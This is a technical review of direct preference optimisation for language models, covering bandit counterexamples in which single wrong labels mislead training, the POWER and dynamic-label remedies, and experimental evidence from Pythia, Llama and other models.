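Earlier researchers, including Dong and colleagues, conjectured that implicit rewards generalise worse because DPO has to teach a model to write good responses, which is harder than judging them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a task in which the model had to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. With Pythia-1B, the implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit reward in 98.0%. Yet the DPO-trained policy wrote no correct routes, even for the graphs it had trained on.

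An implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a correct response can get a high reward and still be very improbable. At β = 0.1, if the reference model produced a response once in a trillion attempts and its implicit reward rose to 1, the trained policy would produce it only about once in 45 million attempts. Razin and colleagues conclude that the need to write good responses doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank them less accurately. That need may still explain why DPO policies perform worse than RLHF policies, as Swamy and colleagues argue.

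## How do poor responses get overvalued and good ones undervalued?

An unseen response has no label at all. A thinly covered response has one or two, and chance may have decided them. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse the damage that such labels can do. They call it reward hacking, the usual name for pursuing an imperfect learned reward at the expense of true quality, and distinguish two types:

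- **Type I reward hacking:** a poor response with little coverage looks better than it is, and training makes it much more likely.
- **Type II reward hacking:** a good response with little coverage looks worse than it is, and training damages a reference model that already favoured it.

A single wrong label can lead DPO to overvalue poor responses and undervalue good ones. In the examples below, the comparisons link all the responses and the DPO loss has a single minimiser, so the data do determine a policy, but it is a bad one.

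### A bad response wins its only comparison

Proposition 1 concerns bandits with three arms, which are the possible responses to one prompt. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and more than half of the data concern the best arms. The policy is a softmax with one logit θ per arm, each between 0 and 1, so no arm can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as another. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, for some of these bandits and any number of comparisons N ≥ 2, DPO, IPO and other methods have at least a 1/(e(1 + e)) chance (about 10%) of producing a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best that the policy class allows.

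The following bandit meets these conditions. Arms 1 and 2 have a reward of 1, and arm 3 has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each arm a probability of one third. Each comparison is between arms 1 and 2 with probability 1 − 1/N, and between arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/N. The best policy in the class sets the logits to (1, 1, 0), which gives the two good arms 42% each and the bad arm 16%. Its average reward is 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the reference model.

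Now suppose that N is 101 and the labels come out as follows:

- Arm 1 beats arm 2 in 50 comparisons.
- Arm 2 beats arm 1 in 50 comparisons.
- Arm 3 beats arm 1 in the one comparison that includes it.

The reference model is uniform, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, and arm 3's logit appears in only one term, −log σ(β(θ₃ − θ₁)). This term falls as θ₃ rises and θ₁ drops, so the minimum is at the edge of the class, with θ₃ = 1 and θ₁ = 0. The loss on the 100 evenly split comparisons is lowest when θ₂ = θ₁, so θ₂ is also 0. The trained policy gives arm 3 a probability of 58% and has an average reward of 0.42, half that of the best policy and well below that of the reference model.

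The 100 comparisons between the good arms don't prevent this, because they contain no information about arm 3. If arm 3 had lost its one comparison, the same reasoning would have produced the logits (1, 1, 0), the best policy in the class, instead of one of the worst.

A separate reward model would make the same mistake. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the best fit to these labels gives arms 1 and 2 a score of 0 and arm 3 a score of 1. Maximising the RLHF objective with those scores and β = 1 gives the same policy as DPO.

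### Where the 10% comes from

The probability in Proposition 1 is the chance that the rare arm appears in exactly one comparison, multiplied by the chance that its label is wrong. Any of the N comparisons could be the one that includes arm 3, so the chance of exactly one is

N · (1/N) · (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

This is 50% when N is 2 and falls towards 1/e, or 36.8%, as N grows. The chance of a wrong label is σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%. The product of the two chances is therefore always above 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 9.9%.

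For N = 101, the possible outcomes are:

| Comparisons that include arm 3 | Chance | Average reward after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.67, if training starts from the reference model |
| One, with the correct label | 27% | 0.84 |
| One, with the wrong label | 10% | 0.42 |
| Two or more | 26% | depends on the labels |

The averages assume that arms 1 and 2 split their comparisons evenly.

The risk doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons, N, grows, because the rare pair's probability is 1/N and the expected number of comparisons that include it stays at one. If the pair's probability stayed at 1% while N grew to 10,000, about 100 comparisons would include arm 3, and the chance that it won at least half of them would be roughly one in a million. Collecting more labels for the same pair therefore corrects this error.

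Preference datasets for language models usually grow by adding comparisons of new responses to new prompts, with one label per comparison, so the number of thinly covered responses grows with the data. If every pair in a collection of 170,000 had a reward gap of 1, about 46,000 labels would be wrong. A wrong label probably does less harm in a language model than in the bandit, because responses share parameters and comparisons of similar responses can outweigh it. How much less depends on whether the dataset contains enough similar responses.

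The Bradley-Terry model also accounts for only one source of wrong labels. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile labelling. If these flipped a further 10% of labels at random, the chance of a wrong label in the bandit would rise from 27% to 32%.

### A good response loses its only comparison

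Proposition 2 assumes the reference model is already the best policy in the class, so training cannot improve on it. For any N ≥ 3, training lowers the average reward by more than 0.1 with the same probability, at least about 10%.

We can get a suitable bandit by reversing the rewards, so that arm 3 has a reward of 1 and the other two arms have a reward of 0. The data distribution stays the same, with arm 3 appearing in only one comparison out of N on average. The reference model has logits of (0, 0, 1), so it chooses arm 3 with a probability of 58% and gets an average reward of 0.58.

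Suppose again that arms 1 and 2 split 100 comparisons evenly, and that arm 3 loses its only comparison to arm 1. The implicit-reward margin for that comparison is

β · [(θ₁ − θ₃) − (0 − 1)] = β · (θ₁ − θ₃ + 1).

In the first expression, 0 and 1 are the reference logits of arms 1 and 3. They shift the margin by a constant but don't change the direction in which it grows. DPO lowers θ₃ to 0 and raises θ₁ to 1, and the tied comparisons raise arm 2 along with arm 1. Arm 3's probability falls from 58% to 16%, and so does the average reward.

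The good arm's probability fell because a wrong label in the data directly trained the model to lower it. This differs from likelihood displacement, where a preferred response loses probability even though its label is right. The two can look alike because in both cases a good response becomes less likely while the loss falls.

### Which methods fail, and why staying close does not help

Rashidinejad and Tian prove these results for several methods besides DPO and IPO. SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. χPO adds a stronger chi-squared penalty to DPO's formula, and DPO+SFT adds a term that rewards probability on preferred responses.

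| Method | Proposition 1 (bad arm overvalued) | Proposition 2 (good arm undervalued) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | fails at every β | fails at every β |
| IPO | fails at every τ | fails for τ up to 1 |
| SimPO | fails at every β | fails at every β |
| χPO | fails for β up to 1/3 | fails for β up to 1 |
| DPO+SFT | not included | fails at every weight on the added term |

In the bandits above, the outcome depends on τ for IPO but not on β for DPO. DPO's loss on a one-sided label keeps falling until the logits reach the edge of the class, and β changes only how fast it falls. IPO stops at a log-ratio gap of 1/(2τ). When the rare arm is good and loses its comparison, IPO with τ = 1 lowers its probability from 58% to 45%, a drop of 0.12. With τ = 2, the drop is only 0.06, below the threshold in the proposition.

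A strong penalty is less helpful when the rare arm is bad. As τ grows, IPO approaches the uniform reference model, whose average reward is 0.18 below that of the best policy. This gap exceeds the 0.15 threshold in Proposition 1, so IPO counts as a failure even if training hardly changes the model. A loss above 0.15 in this bandit therefore doesn't always mean that training did harm, but DPO's loss of 0.42 does, because it is larger than the reference model's.

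Limiting the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can still let a poor response gain probability. In the bandit with a bad rare arm, DPO reaches a policy with a divergence of only 0.12, while the best policy has a divergence of 0.08. A limit of 0.08, just loose enough to permit the best policy, would still let the bad arm's probability rise from 33% to 53%. The divergence measures how far probability has moved, but not whether it moved towards well-tested arms or towards an arm with one lucky win.

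Rashidinejad and Tian add that a divergence penalty can also cause good responses to be undervalued. Some policies far from the reference model are well supported by the data, and a strong penalty keeps training from reaching them. Weakening the penalty doesn't solve this in general, because the change applies to all prompts and may cause poor responses to be overvalued on prompts where the data are thin.

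These examples depend on the mismatch between the reference model and the data. If the uniform reference model had produced the compared arms, about 45 of the 101 comparisons would have set arm 3 against another arm, making its true quality clear. This is why Proposition 1 can include χPO without contradicting χPO's proven guarantee, which assumes that the reference model produced the compared responses. Developers often break that assumption by training one model on comparisons of responses from other models.

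### Do earlier counterexamples rest on weaker assumptions?

Rashidinejad and Tian consider Proposition 1 stronger than three earlier arguments that DPO-style training can go wrong, but their objections to those arguments are only partly right. They say Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues rely on unbounded rewards, Huang and colleagues let parameters change without any data, and Song and colleagues rely on events whose probability approaches zero.

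The unbounded rewards in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument need not be the true rewards. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates the argument for finite data, where the fitted reward gap becomes infinite if every label for a pair favours the same response, even if people actually prefer that response only 60% of the time. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also attributes the problem to the fitting, since removing the learned reward model removes a source of regularisation.

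Proposition 1 excludes this runaway fit by limiting the logits. Without the limit, the same wrong label would drive the bad arm's probability towards 100% and the average reward towards zero. The result is harder to dismiss with the limit, because it shows that the label does substantial damage even when fitted rewards cannot grow without bound. However, the limit doesn't make the setting more realistic, since language models routinely make one response many billions of times as probable as another.

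*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) raises a stronger objection, with a counterexample aimed at DPO+SFT that has two prompts and four actions. On one prompt, a safe action has reward 1/2, one rare action has reward 1, and another has reward 0. The learner may choose between only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare action is the good one. If none of the n comparisons includes either rare action, both reward functions fit equally well, and in the proof, the learner may then choose the wrong one.

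If each action had its own logit, gradient descent would leave the logits of both rare actions at their initial values, but a language model does not have a separate logit for each action. The objection therefore weakens the counterexample as a description of bandits with independent arms, which is also the setting of Proposition 1, but weakens it much less as a warning about language models. The counterexample also does not depend on an unusual event. The probability that the data include neither rare action is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is 6% for n = 2 and rises to nearly 14% for large n.

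The objection to Song and colleagues is the weakest. Their main construction moves probability to a response that the reference model never produces, which involves no unlikely event. Their related example uses a response whose probability shrinks rapidly with n, so that response is almost certain to be missing from the data, and the policy fails when it is missing.

Proposition 1 adds a different kind of failure to the earlier ones. It shows how a wrong label makes training go wrong, whereas Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues show what can happen with no label. It also makes a favourable assumption of its own, that the rare pair's probability is always matched to the size of the dataset.

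### POWER: a robust reward and weighted entropy

Rashidinejad and Tian designed Preference Optimization via Weighted Entropy Robust Rewards (POWER) to prevent overvaluation through pessimism, which means assuming the worst plausible reward where the data provide little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, describes pessimistic methods as generally aiming to penalise regions where the reward estimate is less trustworthy.

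POWER replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

H_w(π) = −Σ_y w(y) · π(y) · log π(y),

where the weights w(y) are positive numbers that the developer chooses. With equal weights, this is ordinary entropy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. The objective for a fixed reward is E[r(y)] + β · H_w(π), and the reference model does not appear in it.

The reward is not fixed, however. POWER looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function, where a reward function pays a price for fitting the comparisons badly:

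max over π, min over r: L(r) + η · (E_π[r] − E_π′[r] + β · H_w(π)).

L(r) is the usual reward-model loss, η sets the strength of the pessimism, and π′ is a baseline policy, which is needed because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. A response with many favourable comparisons keeps a high reward because lowering it would increase L(r) a lot, but a response with one lucky win can receive a low reward because this would increase L(r) only slightly.

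Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, and the problem becomes a single loss. The derivation resembles DPO's. At the best policy for a given reward, shifting a little probability between two responses brings no gain, which requires r(y) − β · w(y) · (log π(y) + 1) to be the same for every response. Reward differences are therefore differences of β · w(y) · (log π(y) + 1), and these go into the Bradley-Terry loss. The robust part adds

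−η · β · E_π′[w(y) · log π(y)],

which rewards the policy for giving probability to responses that the baseline produces.

For language models, Rashidinejad and Tian weight each response by the inverse of its length so that long responses don't dominate just because they have more tokens. In the bandits, every response has length 1, so the weights have no effect and any protection has to come from the added term.

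That term solves the bandit with a bad rare arm. Arms 1 and 2 make up 100 of the 101 preferred responses in the data, so if those responses are used as the baseline, the term raises the probability of both arms and lowers that of arm 3. With β = 1 and any η above 0.1, this effect outweighs the one wrong label, and POWER reaches the best policy, with an average reward of 0.84.

The same push is harmful when the rare arm is good. The winners are still almost all arms 1 and 2, so POWER lowers arm 3's probability to 16%, the same as DPO with the wrong label. This happens even if arm 3 wins its comparison. POWER's loss contains no reference probabilities, so the reference model's correct preference for arm 3 has no effect once training has converged.

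The theory permits this because its guarantees depend on coverage. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER competes with the best policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging, over a policy's own responses, the ratio of the policy's probability to the probability in the data, so lower values mean better coverage. In our example, the best policy has a value of about 6 when the rare arm is bad, because it mostly uses the common arms. When the rare arm is good, the value is about 67, so guarantees that depend on coverage are weak.

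### Dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training to prevent undervaluation. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is proportional to l − σ(u), the difference between the label l and the preference that the policy currently predicts. Normally l stays at 1 for the recorded winner, so the gradient never reaches zero. With dynamic labels, l gradually moves towards the policy's prediction, and the gradient reaches zero when the two are equal.

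Whether a label has much influence depends on which moves faster, the policy or the label. In a simplified version, the margin u on a pair changes at the rate m · (l − σ(u)), where m is the pair's share of the training signal, and the label changes at the rate γ · (σ(u) − l). These two equations keep γu + ml constant. If training starts with u = 0 and l = 1, it ends where

u = (m/γ) · (1 − σ(u)).

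| Training signal relative to label speed (m/γ) | Final margin | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.97 |

When a pair has many comparisons, the policy fits the label before the label has changed much. But when a pair is rare, its label drifts to 0.5 first, so the policy barely changes. Fixed labels would make all three margins grow without limit. In the bandit with a good rare arm, a ratio of 0.01 for the rare pair would leave arm 3 at about 58%, and the wrong label would do no harm.

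The method gives less influence to every label on a rare pair, without detecting which ones are wrong. In the bandit with a bad rare arm, a correct label would have raised the average reward from 0.67 to 0.84, and dynamic labels would prevent nearly all of that gain.

The theory also uses how often each pair occurs and how often each side wins. Language-model datasets rarely repeat a pair, so in practice the single recorded label replaces the estimated preference, and counts can't distinguish rare pairs from common ones. Differences in influence must then come mainly from how quickly the network learns each pair. It presumably learns a pair faster when many other pairs favor the same kind of response, so the method would roughly test how well the rest of the dataset supports a label.

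The full method, POWER-DL, combines the two remedies. They conflict when the rare arm is good, because POWER's added term lowers a rare arm whatever its label, and weakening the label doesn't change that. The combination can protect a good rare arm only if η is small or training stops early.

### Results on language models from 2024

Rashidinejad and Tian trained language models both on an existing preference dataset and on new pairs sampled from the initial model. POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by up to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It also maintained or improved performance on tests of truthfulness, mathematics and instruction following.

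These are large gains for a change of loss function, although they are the largest differences observed and come from 2024 models. They support POWER-DL as a training method more than they support the explanation behind it. POWER-DL differs from DPO in several ways, including length weighting, a loss without a reference model and an added term on preferred responses, so a benchmark score can't show how much of the gain came from handling thinly covered responses better. A more direct test would plant known wrong labels on rare responses and measure how the probabilities of those responses change.

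### The two errors pull against each other

The table compares three ways of handling a single label on a rare arm in the bandits, by the average reward of the resulting policy. Training can follow the label, as DPO does; assume that rare arms are bad, as POWER in effect does here; or ignore the label, as dynamic labels nearly do.

| Rare arm | Its only comparison | DPO | POWER | Label ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
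| Bad | wins (wrong label) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Bad | loses (correct label) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Good | wins (correct label) | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Good | loses (wrong label) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

No column is best in every row. The data alone isn't enough to tell which row applies, because a bad arm with a lucky win and a good arm with a deserved win produce the same dataset. Only the reference model differs between the examples, and its probabilities are useful only if they are a reliable guide to quality.

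Which policy is best on average depends on how often the rare arm is good. If it is equally likely to be good or bad, ignoring the label gives an average reward of 0.62, DPO gives 0.60 and POWER gives 0.50. If it is bad four times out of five, the order reverses, with 0.71 for POWER, 0.68 for DPO and 0.65 for ignoring the label. These averages also depend on the reference model, which here is perfect when the rare arm is good and uninformative when it is bad. A worse reference model would make ignoring the label less attractive.

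In real data, a type of response can be rare because competent models seldom produce anything so bad, or because the models that generated the data were too weak to produce it. Pessimism about rare responses works well in the first case but holds the model back in the second, where the rare responses are the ones most worth learning from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists designing objectives that withstand a misspecified reward among the field's most important open problems.

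A good response can lose probability even without an unlucky label. If arm 3 appeared in no comparison, POWER's added term would still lower its probability to 16%, because all the winners would be arms 1 and 2. DPO has no such term, but when compared responses gain weight, renormalisation lowers the probability of every response outside the data, good or bad.

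## Do real language models show the same behaviour?

Real language models show broadly the same behaviour. Models trained with DPO-style losses can fit their preference data well and still write worse answers than they did earlier in training, and in a few small experiments, unseen outputs gained probability. None of these experiments shows that non-identifiability is the cause, because each result could have another explanation.

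This question is hard to answer partly because a language model has too many possible responses for all their probabilities to be measured. In the decision tree, Rafailov and colleagues could see the probability of all 27 responses. With a language model, researchers can sample responses and judge their quality, which shows what the policy writes but not why. They can also compute exact probabilities for a few texts chosen in advance, but these are a negligible share of what the model could write.

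### Quality rises, then falls

In the same 2024 paper that describes the tree, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used 92,000 preference pairs, three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, and each run made one pass through the data. They then sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts from the models and measured how often GPT-4 preferred them to the summaries in the dataset.

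A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. As the KL divergence grew, win rates generally rose and then fell. The 1B model reached the highest divergences, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO kept divergences lower than the other two losses did, and with the 6.9B model its win rate showed little or no decline. Gemma2-2b, trained on the Helpful and Harmless data, followed the same pattern under DPO and SLiC.

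In many of the runs with a weak penalty, summary quality peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, then fell while the divergence kept growing.

The curves fit a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF in 2023. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and a and b as fitted constants, the score is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, quality peaks at a divergence of about 55. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the match doesn't point to a particular mechanism.

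The test posts were held out, so every summary the models wrote for them was an unseen response. Win rates rose and then fell because training shifted probability first towards better unseen responses and later towards worse ones. The same rise and fall appears in RLHF with an explicit reward model, so it isn't specific to DPO-style losses. That doesn't rule out non-identifiability as a cause, because a reward model's scores for unseen responses are just as undetermined.

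### Good rankings, poor summaries

In the four-response example, policies P and R had the same loss and preference accuracy but wrote different things. If this happens in practice, neither training statistic should reveal much about the quality of a model's output.

Rafailov and colleagues found that under DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. Under IPO, the two were weakly positively correlated, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The correlation disappeared among IPO models of the same size. The loss did not predict the win rate any better than accuracy did.

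Non-identifiability would produce this mismatch, but a simpler possible explanation is that the two metrics use different summaries. Accuracy measures how a policy ranks summaries by other writers, whereas the win rate depends on the policy's own summaries. Even if the data determined a reward uniquely, it could be accurate on the first set and poor on the second.

The log-probability of preferred summaries was more informative than accuracy. As it fell, win rates improved at first, then declined once it had fallen past a certain point. We would expect the early improvement if good unseen summaries were gaining probability, but we can't tell from the preferred summaries' log-probability when worse ones start to gain instead.

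Length may help predict which unseen responses gain probability. For each model, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of its own summaries predicted their log-ratios. Length explained more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, extrapolates from simple features. Length would then be like the shared feature in Song and colleagues' example, where a preference for moderate detail over brevity also raised the probability of exhaustive answers.

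Some of this correlation is automatic, however. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token in the policy's own samples adds a non-negative amount on average. Longer summaries therefore tend to have larger log-ratios even if training has not biased the model towards length. This doesn't explain why the correlation is stronger in weaker models, but it means the correlation's absolute size overstates that bias.

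### Which texts gain probability?

*Rethinking DPO* reports that DPO shifted probability directly to responses outside the data. The experiment trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 pairs. During DPO, the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily, so the lost probability must have gone to other responses.

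The inference is correct, but two long responses start with so little probability that the gain would be unnoticeable in the model's output. The paper argues that similar responses probably lost probability too, which would make the shift much larger, but it didn't measure their probabilities. The learning rate was also extreme, at 100 times the one Rafailov and colleagues used, and the result comes from a single run.

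*Gradient-Gated DPO* tracks how preference training changes the average log-probabilities of unrelated responses, as well as preferred and rejected ones. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M on the Helpful and Harmless data. Gate-DPO, the paper's method, weakens the downward push on a rejected response once it is very improbable.

| Method | Margin between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
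|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under DPO, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35, and that of unrelated responses fell even more. DPO therefore does not favour unseen responses in general. In this experiment, it lowered the log-probability of most of the texts that the paper tracked, while that of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85.

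IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same average margin but gave unrelated responses very different probabilities. The gap between −7.82 for IPO and −1.42 for Gate-DPO means that a typical unrelated response ended up about 600 times less probable under IPO. This is close to what non-identifiability predicts, which is that policies can separate the compared responses equally while giving other responses different probabilities. The match isn't exact, because two policies with the same average margin can have different margins on individual pairs and so different losses.

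The size of the effect varied widely between models. On the Helpful and Harmless data, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 in Pythia-410M and by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised LLaMA-7B's log-probability for preferred responses by 1.13. The two 7B models were trained on the same Helpful and Harmless pairs, so the null space of the comparisons is the same for both, and the difference between their results must come from the networks or their starting points.

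In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 answers. They used the five most probable correct answers as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses, but left the model's single most probable answer out of the pairs. DPO made the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the excluded answer.

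This is a clear case of an unseen response gaining probability in a language model, although it involves only one prompt and one small model. The gain is harmful only if the excluded answer was wrong, which is unclear from the description of the experiment. Jian and colleagues also state a theorem that when DPO lowers the probability of a preferred response, the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most probable output. That can't be true in general, because in Razin and colleagues' tests the preferred answer often lost probability even though it was itself the most probable output.

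### When the data don't match what the model writes

If missing comparisons cause the problem, DPO should do worse when the preference data contain few responses like those the model tends to write. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels pairs of responses for both helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. The starting model had been fine-tuned on Alpaca, a separate collection of instructions and answers.

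The table shows the share of safe responses after each kind of training and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, the model that SafeRLHF's developers released. Separate evaluation models produced both figures.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
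| … and without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| … and without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. It also brings the model's outputs closer to the preference data, and Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to this. But fine-tuning on safe responses makes a model safer even without preference training. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a fine-tuned Llama-2 baseline, which is probably this model before DPO. If so, the model had already gained about ten of the 16 points before DPO began.

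Removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised the safety rate by another 15 points, although those pairs contained nothing unsafe to imitate. A possible explanation, based on Razin and colleagues' results with pairs of similar refusals, is that training on those pairs may have lowered the probability of both safe responses. Xu and colleagues didn't track the probabilities, so this remains a guess. The filter also removed the pairs that trained the model to be helpful, and the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

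In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next round. Four rounds brought the safety rate to 99.9%. This result fits a coverage explanation best, since each round collects comparisons of responses that the model currently writes. However, the procedure also replaces human labels with a reward model's labels and updates the reference model. Relabelling the original pairs with the same reward model would have shown how much of the gain came from the labels alone.

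On the Helpful and Harmless data, iterative DPO again scored between DPO and PPO, with 0.678 from a separate reward model against 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. In a direct comparison of PPO's answers with ordinary DPO's, GPT-4 chose PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

DPO failed most severely at programming. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competition problems. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted up to ten that passed the public tests. Before preference training, it solved 15.2% of problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO reduced it to zero. Xu and colleagues observed that the DPO model wrote many meaningless code fragments.

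Those fragments were almost certainly unseen responses, because the training pairs were real attempts at the problems. The samples therefore show that enough probability moved to poor unseen responses to ruin the model. They can't show whether the loss permitted this or an unstable training run caused it. Iterative DPO did slightly better, at 3.2%, still far below the starting model.

### Better preferred responses help most

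In a later study, *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the responses and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. They started from a stronger model, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, and gathered five responses to each prompt. A reward model ranked the responses from best to worst, and different DPO runs used different pairs from the same five.

Models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response paired with a better one, had the following length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 12.7%.

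| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred response from low to best quality added almost 11 points. Keeping the best response as the preferred one and replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst added about three points. In another comparison, widening the quality gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added at most 1.4 points.

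Pan and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let p_w(y) be the probability that y appears as a preferred response and p_l(y) the probability that it appears as a rejected one. If the data-collecting process draws the two responses in a pair independently, then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [p_w(y)/p_l(y)]^(1/β).

For an unseen response, both probabilities are zero. The ratio 0/0 is undefined, so the formula does not determine the response's probability. This agrees with the null-space argument.

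Their Theorem 4.1 goes further and states that a gradient descent step doesn't change the probability of a response outside the data. This is too strong, because renormalisation and shared parameters can both change it. For example, the win rate in their own results nearly tripled on test prompts, where every answer the model could give lay outside the training pairs.

Using the model's own samples as rejected responses in 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. This gain was larger than any from varying the quality of the other rejected responses, which suggests that comparisons involving the model's current outputs help in themselves. With low-quality preferred responses, the gain was only 1.9 points. Raising the share from 10% to 20% brought no further improvement, and truthfulness scores fell slightly when the preferred responses were good.

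This approach resembles ordinary fine-tuning in the limit where the preferred responses are fixed and every rejected response is a fresh sample from the current policy. The gradient of log π(y), averaged over the policy's own samples, is always zero, so for small β the downward pushes nearly cancel, leaving mainly the upward push on the preferred responses. The experimental results were consistent with this. This version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the same preferred responses. Most of the benefit came from the preferred responses, even though any response the policy might write can appear in the loss.

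### How current models use DPO

Most of these measurements come from models that are old and small by current standards, but DPO remains in use. For open models from 2026, some developers still train on fixed preference pairs, some sample new pairs during training, and some do both.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes ordinary offline DPO on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training starts from the fine-tuned version of each model, which is also the reference model. The developers set β to 0.5, five times the default in the original DPO experiments, so a given reduction in the loss requires much less movement away from the reference model.

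The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026) were also trained with DPO, on more than 200,000 pairs. The developers started from public preference collections, rewrote the prompts, and had a frontier language model critique each response and supply a preferred one. Pan and colleagues' results support using such strong preferred responses. But text from a different model may be unlike anything the trained model would write, the kind of mismatch that worried Xu and colleagues.

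*Apertus 1.5* (2026) combines offline and online DPO. Its recipe, which differs between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, includes offline DPO on 245,898 pairs scored by a large Qwen model. A later online stage takes the prompts from another preference dataset and discards its responses, so the comparisons involve new ones. The developers report that adding the offline stage improved the model's capabilities in all areas.

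For *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy and has a reward model rank them. Mistral found that this matched human preferences clearly better than offline DPO, and considers it particularly important for preventing faults that come from the model itself, such as responses that never end. Sampling helps because it finds responses that are missing from the preference data but have become probable. No annotator would think to include an endless response, but a model that starts producing them will soon generate one during training, and the reward model can then mark it down.

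The popularity of sampling doesn't prove that missing responses were the problem with offline data, since a newer reward model or better prompts could also help. Continued use of offline DPO doesn't show that the problem is harmless, either. Developers stop training early, choose β by experiment and keep the best-scoring version, which may avoid the declines that Rafailov and colleagues observed without removing the cause.

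### Telling the explanations apart

The most familiar alternative is ordinary overfitting, in which a model trained many times on the same examples can memorise them and get worse on new ones. This could well have contributed to the results in *Rethinking DPO*, which made 100 passes over the data, and *Gradient-Gated DPO*, which made five or six. But it is a poor explanation for a decline that begins a quarter of the way through the first pass, when the model has not trained on any pair twice. At that stage, each update is based on an estimate of the loss on new pairs. If the summaries still get worse, the more likely problem is that lowering the loss, even on new pairs, no longer improves them.

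Label noise can also make a model worse, as it did in the bandits with a single wrong label. But it can't explain the failures in programming, where tests decide whether a program is correct. On APPS, another set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and labelled them using the tests. Iterative DPO still reduced the share of introductory problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. Likelihood displacement could still explain such failures, because it can happen even with accurate labels, and correct and incorrect programs often share most of their tokens.

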